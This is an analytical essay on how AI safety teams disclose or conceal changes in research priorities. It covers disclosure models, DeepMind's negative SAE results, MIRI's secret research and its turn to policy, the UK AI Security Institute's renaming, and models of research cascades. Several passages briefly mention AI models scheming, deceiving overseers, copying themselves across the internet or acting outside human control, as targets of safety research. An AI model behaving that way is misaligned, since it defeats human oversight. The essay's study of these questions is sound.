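A team with a verdict of 45 publishes its mildly disappointing news because readers would otherwise assume something worse. A team with a verdict of 10 stays silent and benefits from being mistaken for one that is still working. Because readers can't tell these silent teams apart, they also lower their estimate of teams with no verdict from 50 to 41, although those teams have concealed nothing.

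The threshold depends on how many teams readers believe have reached a verdict. If they believe nine in ten have, the threshold falls to about 24. So a large team that has worked on a method for years will find it harder to stay silent without arousing suspicion than a small group that started last spring.

The threshold also depends on how much speaking or staying silent harms a team. If speaking does as much harm as a 10-point fall in readers' opinion, perhaps by taking staff time or helping rivals, the threshold rises to about 52, and even some teams with slightly better than average verdicts say nothing. If staying silent does that much harm instead, the threshold falls to about 32. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which an American regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A team that drops a research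 agenda usually has no such duty to report, but former staff may reveal what happened and damage its reputation.

Kartik and colleagues' main result applies when several parties each hold separate evidence on one question, as laboratories testing the same method do. If concealing evidence is a greater burden than disclosing it, disclosure by one team encourages the others to disclose. A team hiding a bad result expects other teams' evidence to lower readers' opinion towards what it privately knows, so it gains less by hiding. If disclosing is the greater burden, disclosure by one team discourages the others. A team on the verge of disclosing then has better evidence than readers infer from its silence, and it can expect other teams' evidence to correct that impression without taking on the burden itself. Adding more laboratories to an agenda can therefore make each of them either more or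 less open about it.

All these calculations assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence, but people are worse at this than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which some participants could choose whether to share information with others. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Readers of AI safety research get little such feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent team had concluded. Silence may therefore benefit teams more in practice than the figure of 41 implies.

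### Why Google DeepMind published bad news

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published what looks like a verdict well below 41 on fundamental SAE research. Smith and colleagues explained that they did not consider the results a good fit for a paper, but thought the research community might benefit from seeing them in a less formal format.

A team that regularly publishes informal progress updates needs little extra effort to include a disappointing result, and its readers might notice if it left one out. One progress update from Google DeepMind, modelled on the monthly updates of Anthropic's interpretability team, included negative results and small investigations that fell short of the DeepMind team's standard for a paper.

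The same update had said that the team's two main goals were to make SAEs work on larger models and to do more basic science on them. Readers therefore knew that the team was studying SAEs and would eventually form an opinion of them. In Dye's terms, if the team had stayed silent, readers would not have believed for long that it had nothing to report.

Other groups were also publishing disappointing results on SAEs. Economists have found that the prospect of bad news coming out elsewhere can lead a manager to release it first. This may have had some influence on Smith and colleagues, though they did not give it as a reason.

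The simplest explanation is probably that the model wrongly assumes every team wants its agenda to look good. A team leaving an agenda may care more about showing good judgement, and it gains little if outsiders go on admiring a method it no longer trusts. Google DeepMind's researchers also had a large company paying for their work and other projects to move to. A small charity with one agenda and a few donors would have more to lose. This is conjecture about motives, but it fits what the DeepMind team did.

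Such posts don't show that safety teams are generally open about failure, because teams that published bad news are easier to find than teams that withheld it.

### MIRI's secret research

MIRI is a more revealing case because it announced its change of priorities and explained why it would keep most of the findings secret. It told supporters in 2017 that it was starting a new research programme. In November 2018 it described the programme's themes and said that most of the results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would keep them internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

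One theme was a search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align. These would replace gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network through many small adjustments. The programme also involved writing software to test ideas, much of it in Haskell. MIRI declined to publish the technical details.

MIRI gave several reasons for its secrecy in a post published under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares. Its staff believed they had little time before someone built dangerous AI, and thought they would progress faster if they did not have to explain and defend half-formed ideas. Soares compared their work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded good intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. Most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce those intuitions to a few equations.

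MIRI also worried that its ideas might help people build more powerful AI. Soares used two comparisons to explain why nobody could tell in advance whether they would. MIRI's discoveries might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and makes a computer's results more trustworthy but no faster. In that case, MIRI should publish them widely. Or they might resemble probability theory, which does not by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat but was central to developing the systems that can. Publishing discoveries of that kind might do harm.

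According to Soares, this worry made many of the researchers hold back from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through. At MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to share nothing outside, they reported thinking more freely. Secrecy let them discuss an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely. The evidence for this benefit came from the researchers' own impressions, including those of Soares, and MIRI did not compare what they produced with and without secrecy.

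MIRI expected the costs to be "substantial" and listed them:

- It would have more trouble attracting and judging new researchers.
- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get less scientific feedback from outside.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

MIRI planned to offset some of the difficulty that secrecy caused in recruiting, and hoped engineers would join because of the general aims it described. It was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, since it thought few of them had any use for its early ideas. It expected to face most of the other drawbacks in full. MIRI also acknowledged in its post that the longer it kept a finding secret, the more likely someone else was to waste time rediscovering it.

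Such a policy changes what readers can infer from silence, because MIRI adopted it before knowing how the research would turn out, whereas the teams in Dye's model choose silence after seeing their verdicts. If MIRI had withheld everything, readers could have learned nothing from the absence of results, since it would have withheld successes and failures alike. But it allowed itself exceptions, so a sceptic could suspect, with no way to check, that it would find a safety benefit in releasing whatever made it look good.

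MIRI disclosed a failure in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), which quoted Soares as saying that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, too hard a problem or a wrong theory. He and Yudkowsky also felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff were leaving for other work, some were trying to rescue the project, and others had turned to new experiments.

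The announcement was useful to anyone considering working at MIRI or donating to it, because they learned that the main programme was ending and had no replacement yet. Other researchers learned much less, because most of the work remained undisclosed and MIRI warned that its public papers were not representative of the rest. An outsider who wanted to try something similar could not find out which approaches had failed or look for the mistake. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, gave readers enough detail to argue over whether their experiment had tested the right thing.

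Secrecy may also have contributed to the failure by depriving the project of outside criticism, one of the drawbacks MIRI had foreseen. Soares did not list this as a possible cause, and outsiders cannot judge whether it was one while the research stays private.

The expected difficulty in raising money did not stop MIRI's work. MIRI reported about $6.4 million in support during 2020, of which $4.38 million came from Open Philanthropy, and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million. These figures show that a large funder would support an organisation whose main results the public could not see, although they don't show how much MIRI would have raised if it had published its research. MIRI already had the year's money when it told donors that the project had failed, which probably made the admission less risky.

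### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI changed its priorities again in 2023, ranking policy and communications above research, and explained why in January 2024. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because new AI models were more capable than some of them had expected. The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than the leaders expected. MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its founders had set out in 2000 to build such AI as quickly as possible, but by about 2003 the organization had turned to the problem of making AI safe.

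MIRI could hardly avoid announcing this change, because its campaign had to be public. In a follow-up on its communications strategy, MIRI wrote that it wanted major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. The January post also included a dissent from someone at MIRI, who thought research remained the organisation's greater strength in the medium to long term. The dissenter also expected more impact from persuading laboratory leaders and scientists than from seeking substantial regulation within the next one to three years. MIRI had little to gain by publishing this disagreement, which makes the rest of its account somewhat easier to believe.

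Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were divided. One supporter admired the "impressive epistemic humility" of a leading research organisation willing to put other work first. Another asked whether staff hired for their technical skills could do such different work. A critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research.

One commenter attacked MIRI's honesty, citing an earlier, very pessimistic post by Yudkowsky known as "Death with Dignity". The commenter later apologised for the tone but noted that more readers had agreed with the comment than disagreed, and inferred that almost as many people distrusted MIRI's public statements as trusted them. Votes on one forum comment are poor evidence of how widely MIRI is trusted. Another commenter replied that people they had spoken to usually found MIRI candid, whether or not they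 liked it.

Later in 2024 a forum user called Roko asked what MIRI was doing. A member of its communications team replied that making the change was much of the reason the year had "looked quieter, from the outside", and that the team was working on longer projects it would announce later. If so, MIRI was quiet because it had little to show yet, which Dye's argument allows for, but an outsider could not have distinguished this from a strategy in trouble. According to an automatic summary posted under the end-of-year update from MIRI (2024), the organisation had reserves for two years of spending and uncertain funding after that. Reserves on that scale make it easier for an organisation to get through a year with little to announce.

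### From "Safety" to "Security"

A government body has to consider ministers, voters and allies as well as researchers. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) linked the new name to the Trump administration's move away from safety as a main goal, and noted that members of Congress wanted to rename the American institute too.

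The British government gave other reasons. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the name reflected a focus on serious dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The press release called this a "reset" but also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

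Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He told her that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also warned that future dangers might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this. The press release had not mentioned danger from the models themselves. Kyle could reassure the committee about the institute's older concerns while using the new name to present it to allies and the public as a security body.

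A new name does little to commit a government to new priorities, and a government that wanted good relations with Washington would have had reason to adopt it whatever it intended to do with the institute. The timing makes this motive plausible, but neither the press release nor Kyle's letter confirms it.

Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described a significant departure from the institute's original mandate. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute took the partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to military and national security uses of AI. In *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, MacKenzie quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, as saying that "the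 title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on".

Much of the AI Security Institute's safety work continued after it changed its name. The research agenda it published under the new name included AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight, AI that manipulates people, and the effects of AI on society. One team had built 50 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the institute's alignment researchers explained their plans for work on systems that pursue harmful courses of action outside human control. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) announced that a programme of alignment grants was supporting 60 projects, with a total of £27 million from the institute and its partners.

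A reader who knew only the AI Security Institute's name would probably have expected it to do less of this work. The clearest changes were the new criminal misuse team and the explicit exclusion of bias and free speech. It is harder to tell whether the institute also moved people and money between its other research agendas, because its published agenda describes topics and methods but not the staff or budget for each. The published agenda also omits some of the work, since the institute considers some of its methods and objectives too sensitive to publish.

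## How does an announcement change what other researchers work on?

When a team leaves a research agenda, researchers elsewhere can follow the team, take over the work it dropped or carry on as before. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of such choices, which show when each response helps the field. The reactions to the 2025 interpretability announcements offer a partial test of these models.

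### Why a field should not put everyone on its best agenda

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or build models of it by educated guesswork. If X-rays are the better method, the first few chemists to use them add a lot to the chance of success, but the fiftieth adds very little and would probably contribute more by trying guesswork. Chemistry may therefore do best when some people work on a method that everyone agrees is less promising.

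If each chemist picks the method most likely to work, they will all pick X-rays. Kitcher suggested that vanity can help, because a chemist who wants a prize cares about their own chance of winning it. That chance shrinks as a method becomes crowded, so some chemists will switch to the less crowded one. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, summarizes the conclusion that fame-seeking scientists may do better as a community than scientists who care only about the truth.

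Michael Strevens took the argument further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all the credit. Society gains little when a second person discovers the same thing, so Strevens argued that the rule steers researchers roughly to where they do the most good. Credit is only part of what motivates AI safety researchers, who also need salaries and access to AI models. Both arguments work best if researchers know how many others are working on each agenda, and they may not know this after an unannounced change.

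### Ten teams and two agendas

Suppose ten teams are divided between two research agendas, A and B. An agenda with *n* teams produces results worth 10√*n*, so one team produces 10, four produce 20 and nine produce 30. Because each extra team adds less than the one before, the total is highest when five teams work on each agenda, at 2 × 10√5, or about 44.7.

Four teams now leave A for B without telling anyone. The one team still on A produces 10 and the nine on B produce 30, for a total of 40. If the others find out and four of them move to A, the total returns to 44.7. But if the last team on A hears the news, decides that the agenda is finished and leaves as well, the ten teams on B produce only 31.6, and the loss nearly triples.

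Kitcher's prize-seekers would correct this imbalance if they knew that only one team was working on A. If the teams on an agenda share the credit equally, each of the nine teams on B gets 3.3, and any one of them could get 7.1 by joining the team on A. But a team that still believes there are five teams on each agenda expects 4.5 from staying and 4.1 from moving, so it stays.

All this assumes that A is as good as B, but the four teams may have left because A disappointed them. Suppose A turns out to be worth only 4√*n*:

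| Teams on A | Teams on B | Total if A is worth 10√*n* | Total if A is worth 4√*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 44.7 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 43.8 | 33.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

If A is the weaker agenda, the four departures raise the total from 31.3 to 34.0, and teams that replace the ones that left out of loyalty to A undo the improvement. But the last team on A should still stay, because the total would fall to 31.6 if it left too.

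Readers of an announcement that a team has left A learn that A has room for more people, which is a reason to join. They also learn that some of those who knew A best no longer thought it the best use of their time, which is a reason to keep away. In this example, restoring A to five teams is better than leaving it with one only if A is worth more than about 6.2√*n*. A reader who cannot tell whether A is worth 10√*n* or 4√*n* should prefer five teams to one if they think the higher value is at least 36% likely. If the two values are equally likely, the best number for A is three teams, so two of the nine should go back.

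The reasons in an announcement therefore matter to other researchers as well as to funders. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE work because SAEs had disappointed it, but it still thought they were useful for some purposes. A reader who agreed would conclude that some people should leave SAE research and others should stay, though the team did not suggest how many.

### If an agenda needs several teams

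Some agendas may produce little until several teams share software and check one another's results. Suppose an agenda with fewer than three teams produces nothing. When four of A's five teams leave, the total now falls from 44.7 to 30, because the team that stays produces nothing.

Getting teams to return to A also becomes harder. If one team returns, the total drops further, to 28.3, because B has lost a team and A still produces nothing. If two return together, the total rises to 43.8 when A is as good as B, or to 33.4 when A is the weaker agenda. Neither team has a reason to return first. They would need to know each other's plans, and a departing team can help by naming the groups still working on the agenda.

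Agent foundations, the theoretical agenda that MIRI largely left in 2024, may be a real example of an agenda dropping below the size it needs. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations' share of AI safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Dropping below that size would explain such a steep fall, but most of the fall could also come from growth in other AI safety research, since papers on attacking and constraining chat models multiplied over the same years.

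### Copying other people's choices

Researchers often cannot judge an agenda's quality themselves, so they look at what others have chosen. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee showed how sensible people can make bad choices by following others, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper.

Banerjee described 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Restaurant A has a slightly better reputation, but 99 people have private evidence that B is better, and only one has evidence for A. If that one person chooses first, they go to A. The second person sees this, and it cancels out their own evidence for B, so they follow A's reputation and go there too. The third person learns nothing from that choice, because the second person would have gone to A whatever their own evidence was. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second and also chooses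 A, as does everyone after them. All 100 end up in A, although nearly all the evidence favoured B.

Economists call it an information cascade when successive people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so their choices add no information. To see how often a cascade goes wrong, suppose that teams decide one after another whether to stay on an agenda or leave. Each team has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and sees earlier teams' decisions but not their evidence. If the earlier decisions and its own evidence point equally strongly in opposite directions, a team follows its own evidence.

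1. The first team follows its own evidence.
2. The second team also follows its own evidence. If that disagrees with the first team's choice, the two are equally strong and the second team trusts itself.
3. If the first two teams made the same choice, the third copies them whatever its own evidence, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later team does the same.
4. If the first two teams chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third team is in the position of the first.

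The probability that the first two teams are both right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining cases the process starts again. About 15.5% of cascades therefore settle on the wrong choice (0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09)). A cascade begins after three or four decisions on average, and it is just as likely to be wrong if hundreds of teams later join it. If 25 teams instead pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

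A well-informed laboratory can make the outcome worse by choosing first. Suppose its evidence is right 80% of the time, and each other team's is right 70% of the time. The other teams then have good reason to trust the laboratory over themselves, so they all copy it immediately. The whole field is wrong 20% of the time, compared with 15.5% when the first team is no better informed than the rest. The laboratory's evidence would have to be right about 84.5% of the time for its choosing first to do no harm.

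Copying a laboratory's priorities does the most damage when researchers can see its choices but not its reasons. They are nearly in that position when an unannounced change leaks out through departures or gossip. If the laboratory announces the change and includes data, they can weigh its evidence against their own and may find that evidence weaker than the laboratory's reputation suggested.

Cascades are also easy to break. However many teams have joined, their choices provide only as much evidence as the first two teams' choices, which give odds of about 5.4 to 1. One published result that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1, which outweighs all of them. So a single detailed negative result can rightly end years of enthusiasm if most teams were copying earlier ones.

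Unlike Banerjee's diners, researchers keep learning after they choose, and can change their minds. But they learn about an agenda mainly from people who still work on it.

### Can researchers hear too much from one another?

Zollman (2007) studied this problem using a model devised by two economists. In the model, scientists repeatedly choose between an old method, whose success rate they all know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks best, records the results and shares them with certain colleagues. They learn about the new method only while at least one of them is using it. If its first results are unlucky and everyone hears of them, all the scientists return to the old method and never discover their mistake.

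In computer simulations, Zollman found that a community could be more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, but that it also took longer to reach a conclusion.

Suppose a new method works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. Three teams each try the new method five times and drop it if it works in fewer than half of the trials.

- If the teams pool their 15 trials, all three drop the better method about 21% of the time.
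- If each looks only at its own five, all three drop it about 3% of the time.

When teams keep their results to themselves, in about two cases out of three at least one of them abandons a good method that it might have kept had it seen more data. But nearly always, another team keeps working on the method and can later show that abandoning it was a mistake.

In a second paper, from 2010, Zollman illustrated the danger with stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused them, but most researchers gave up the idea after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Zollman argued that a field needs what he called transient diversity, with researchers spread over several theories for long enough to test each properly. In passages quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*,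 he noted that limiting what scientists hear or giving them strong initial opinions can produce this diversity, but that doing both makes the disagreement last too long.

*Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examined Zollman's model and found that advising scientists to reduce contact works badly under most conditions, so the model is not a good argument for silence. Less contact helps mainly when learning is very hard, with few scientists, little data and almost equally good options. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* raised the question of whether transient diversity, in which scientists pursue different theories for a while before agreeing, is what makes research efficient at all. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warned that arrangements which keep scientists on different theories can also delay agreement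 on a successful one.

AI safety has some of the features that make learning hard, including few teams and noisy tests. Many people in the field also think time is short, so slow agreement would be unusually harmful. A funder can avoid most of this trade-off by paying a few teams to continue with an agenda that others have left, while everyone publishes what they find. Wu and O'Connor consider it promising for funding bodies to maintain diversity by coordinating research topics.

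### When the announcer wants company

An organisation that changes direction may want other researchers to follow, because they could supply tools, future staff and collaborators, and their arrival would make the decision look wise. If so, the organisation has a reason to overstate the case for moving.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information someone with such a bias can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In one possible application to research, an announcer knows what share of outside researchers should move to a new agenda. Readers want to match that share exactly, but know only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The announcer wants the share who move to be 10 percentage points higher than it should be.

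Readers cannot rely on a precise figure. If they did, an announcer who knew that 50% of researchers should move would say 60%. But a vague statement can be honest. In the most informative outcome, the announcer says "a few should move" when the right share is below 30% and "many should move" when it is above. Readers respond to "a few" by moving 15% of researchers, the average of the range below 30%, and to "many" by moving 65%. An announcer who knows the right share is 20% would like 30% to move. Because 15% is closer to 30% than 65% is, the announcer truthfully says "a few".

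An announcer with a smaller bias can convey more detail. With a bias of 5 points, it can make three distinct statements. At 25 points or more, nothing it says is informative, so readers should ignore it.

Google DeepMind's team openly wanted other researchers to adopt its new approach, but did not say in its December 2025 post how many should. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts this kind of vague advice from an announcer who wants somewhat more followers than is ideal for the field, though honest uncertainty would also produce it. The team also conceded that complete reverse-engineering might still succeed, which a team interested only in recruits would have had reason to leave out.

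The opposite bias is also possible. A laboratory that stops doing some kind of research may still hope to use other people's results. It would therefore prefer others to continue, and might understate its disappointment.

### How interpretability researchers responded

Some researchers defended the older goal almost immediately. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued in a personal capacity that it was far from dead. He compared complete understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers watch every step of a running program. Without one, they add lines that print a few values and guess at the rest. Gao thought full understanding would make it much easier to tell, for example, whether an AI model was scheming, and would be more likely to hold for future systems that look very different from today's.

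Gao also offered evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers had explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit (a set of connected parts) containing more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. His team could now explain behaviours of about the same complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not exact, because his team had trained new models designed to be easy to understand, but he guessed that the methods could be extended to existing models.

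Gao also identified a problem with credit that neither Kitcher's nor Strevens's argument solves. On the strictest tests of whether a circuit explanation is right, every existing method scores zero. Progress means meeting stricter tests, but a paper that does so may look no more impressive than earlier work that met looser ones. Nobody wants to write such papers, and Gao thought the field would have to learn to value them.

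People disagreed less about what to do than the contrasting labels suggest. Nanda and Lindsey had both commented on drafts of Gao's piece. One critic thought no person could ever hold all the detail of an AI model in their head, but still liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue. Another reader was pleased that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, which is the division of labour that Kitcher recommended.

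David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, was asked for his opinion of the pragmatic turn at a workshop that month. His answer, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), urged researchers to leave time for questions without a practical use, such as what it means to think. His example was Venetian glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, which he considers one of the most important inventions in history. In 1609 Galileo used their glass to build a telescope that magnified twentyfold, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary because the telescope could spot distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, with no practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

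A reader objected that Galileo was already absorbed in the dispute over whether the Earth moves, not idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the text. The story is good evidence that curiosity can have enormous benefits, but one success doesn't show how many people a field should assign to it. Galileo was one person, and he relied on glass from Venice's many spectacle-makers. A supporter of the pragmatic approach could accept all of this.

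Richard Ngo worried about what the next generation of researchers would aim for. He doubted that researchers can plan important discoveries by asking which work will have the most impact within ten years, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so. He thought much of AI safety had stopped even hoping to solve the central problem, and that newcomers might give up on it before they knew what they were giving up. After some pushback, he clarified that he was mainly criticizing other parts of the field, which he considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and one pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had helped create the dangers of AI.

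In terms of the ten-team example, Ngo was concerned that an agenda might fall below its minimum size. An agenda that loses its experienced people has nobody to train new ones, and later researchers may not recognise it as an option.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responded to both Nanda and Gao by proposing a third approach, in which researchers train AI assistants to do the interpreting. In one example, part of the assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. A second part receives only that list and must answer questions about how the model will behave. People can inspect the list and check the answers. The announcement had prompted somebody to publicise a new agenda, a response that a theoretical model with only two agendas leaves out.

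### Was the earlier enthusiasm a cascade?

Dan Hendrycks, a longstanding critic of mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda for the announcement because "most people pivot quietly". He also thought the disappointment was entirely foreseeable. He attributed the approach's years of dominance partly to a culture of "genius worship". If that is right, the field had been in something like a cascade, and the announcements helped to end it.

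Some facts are consistent with this explanation. A few employers and funders influenced which research agendas had jobs, and Google DeepMind's team acknowledged that it had learned little from its first months of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Other facts fit a cascade less well. Early SAE work had produced findings that later arrivals could examine for themselves, so they didn't have to rely only on other people's choices. Researchers also began publishing serious doubts within about a year and a half of *Towards Monosemanticity*. From outside, a cascade looks the same as a reasonable bet that many people made independently and that failed. In a true cascade, people privately doubt the choice they are copying, but nobody seems to have asked SAE researchers at the time what they would have done on their own evidence.

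The same question applies to the researchers who left SAE research after March 2025. Some had seen its faults firsthand, and others may have left because Google DeepMind did.

### Did people leave?

The available publication counts suggest no general move away from SAE research. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language technology: 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, although it covered 2026 only up to 12 October.

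The mix of topics changed more than the total. Studies of speech and of models that handle images as well as text rose from one in 2025 to 11 in 2026, accounting for most of the increase. Studies on designing better SAEs, the kind of fundamental work that Google DeepMind cut back, fell from 12 to 10. A difference of two papers could easily be chance, though it could also be an early sign of researchers moving from improving SAEs to using them. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that their figures are not a growth curve. They selected the studies for a critical survey and dated each by its published version, so a 2026 paper may report work that began before either Google DeepMind announcement.

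Estimates of staff are rougher. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an entry in an online directory of safety research, puts the number of people working full-time on such methods at 50 to 100. The estimate is undated, but the entry lists Google DeepMind's negative results among the critiques, so the page is later than March 2025. Nanda co-authored roughly a quarter of the forty or so outputs listed. Those papers show how long a team's old work keeps appearing after the team changes direction, and how much of this agenda's output involved the researcher whose team was cutting back.

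Individual projects suggest the same pattern. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* included a new type of SAE from the company's fellowship programme. Chanin's 2026 conference paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, still called SAEs a core interpretability tool. But it found that two of the measures in the standard set of SAE tests were too unreliable to use, and that even the best measure was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design. This supports Google DeepMind's complaint that researchers had been improving scores without knowing what the scores meant. Chanin's remedy, however, was to build better tests rather than move most of the effort elsewhere, as Google DeepMind did.

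Interest in understanding networks from the bottom up has also continued. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discussed two recent posts from the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire argued that a network's individual neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed, and reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The writer admired the work but asked what texts it was based on, since an explanation is most valuable in situations nobody has seen before. This kind of research may also have financial backing. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest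 in one Goodfire researcher's work.

Most counts of papers on mechanistic interpretability as a whole end too early to show the effect of the announcements. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched a publication database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 papers from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which covered different publications, counted 100 papers in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, and forecast 300 to 500 a year by 2027. The growth in 2025 came in the same year as the SAE announcement, but before the larger announcement in December could have had any effect.

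*Whose Safety?* appears to show the opposite trend. It found that research on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The decline began years before the announcements, which came late in this period, so Google DeepMind did not start it. The field was also growing, and the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability was increasing even as the broader category's share fell.

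Researchers may have changed the standards they apply to their work more than the topics they study. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, found that even researchers who study interpretability for safety were pursuing different approaches. It also asked whether tasks such as detecting deception could be done equally well without interpretability. Google DeepMind had made that question central to its new approach, though other critics had been asking it for longer.

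### What the counts cannot show about cause

A team that moves in the same direction after an announcement may have other reasons for doing so. Anthropic's shift towards practical work began around the time of Google DeepMind's December 2025 post and went in the same direction. But Google DeepMind had cited Anthropic's earlier work on Sonnet 4.5, and the reasons Lindsey gave were mostly about new demands from safety work. Both teams were watching the same technology change, and would probably have moved closer together without reading each other's posts. Anthropic's announcement is too recent to have affected any of these counts.

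The effect of the March 2025 announcement is similarly hard to isolate. Other groups published disappointing results on SAEs at about the same time, so a student who dropped the subject that spring may have been reacting to those. Published papers also don't record the projects that people decided not to start. To measure the announcement's effect, someone would need to know what researchers were planning before they read it and what they did afterwards. Records of applications to fellowships and doctoral programmes might show this, but no published study seems to have used them.

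The announcements could therefore have had a large effect even though the number of SAE studies rose. If researchers would have produced 90 SAE studies by October 2026 without the announcements, the 66 in the survey are far fewer than there would have been. If they would have produced 60, the announcements may have attracted people, perhaps by making the faults of SAEs worth studying.

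## What happens to trust when an organisation changes its stated priorities?

Researchers who change their plans in response to an announcement assume that the organisation means what it has written and will not reverse course a few months later. The risk in assuming this depends on whether the organisation has made a forecast or a promise, which many public statements about AI safety leave unclear.

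### Forecasts and promises

Central banks have had the same difficulty. In January 2012 the committee that sets American interest rates announced that it expected to keep them exceptionally low until "late 2014". Economists disagreed about whether the committee was predicting a weak economy, in which low rates would be the right policy anyway, or promising to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner.

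*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two ways to read a central bank's statements about future policy. A Delphic statement, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and what the bank will probably do about it. An Odyssean statement binds the bank, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. In research planning, a statement of intent is Delphic, since it forecasts what an organisation expects to do and can be revised without breaking the organisation's word. A commitment is Odyssean, because the organisation promises to act in a stated way even if it later prefers not to.

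Readers treat many announcements as forecasts, whatever the speaker intended. Campbell and colleagues studied how professional forecasters responded between 1994 and 2007 when the Federal Reserve's policy committee unexpectedly signalled higher interest rates. Higher rates normally slow the economy and raise unemployment, but the forecasters lowered their unemployment predictions, apparently because they inferred that the committee had good news about the economy that they had not yet seen. Researchers who hear that a laboratory has left an agenda similarly infer that the laboratory knows something about the agenda that they do not.

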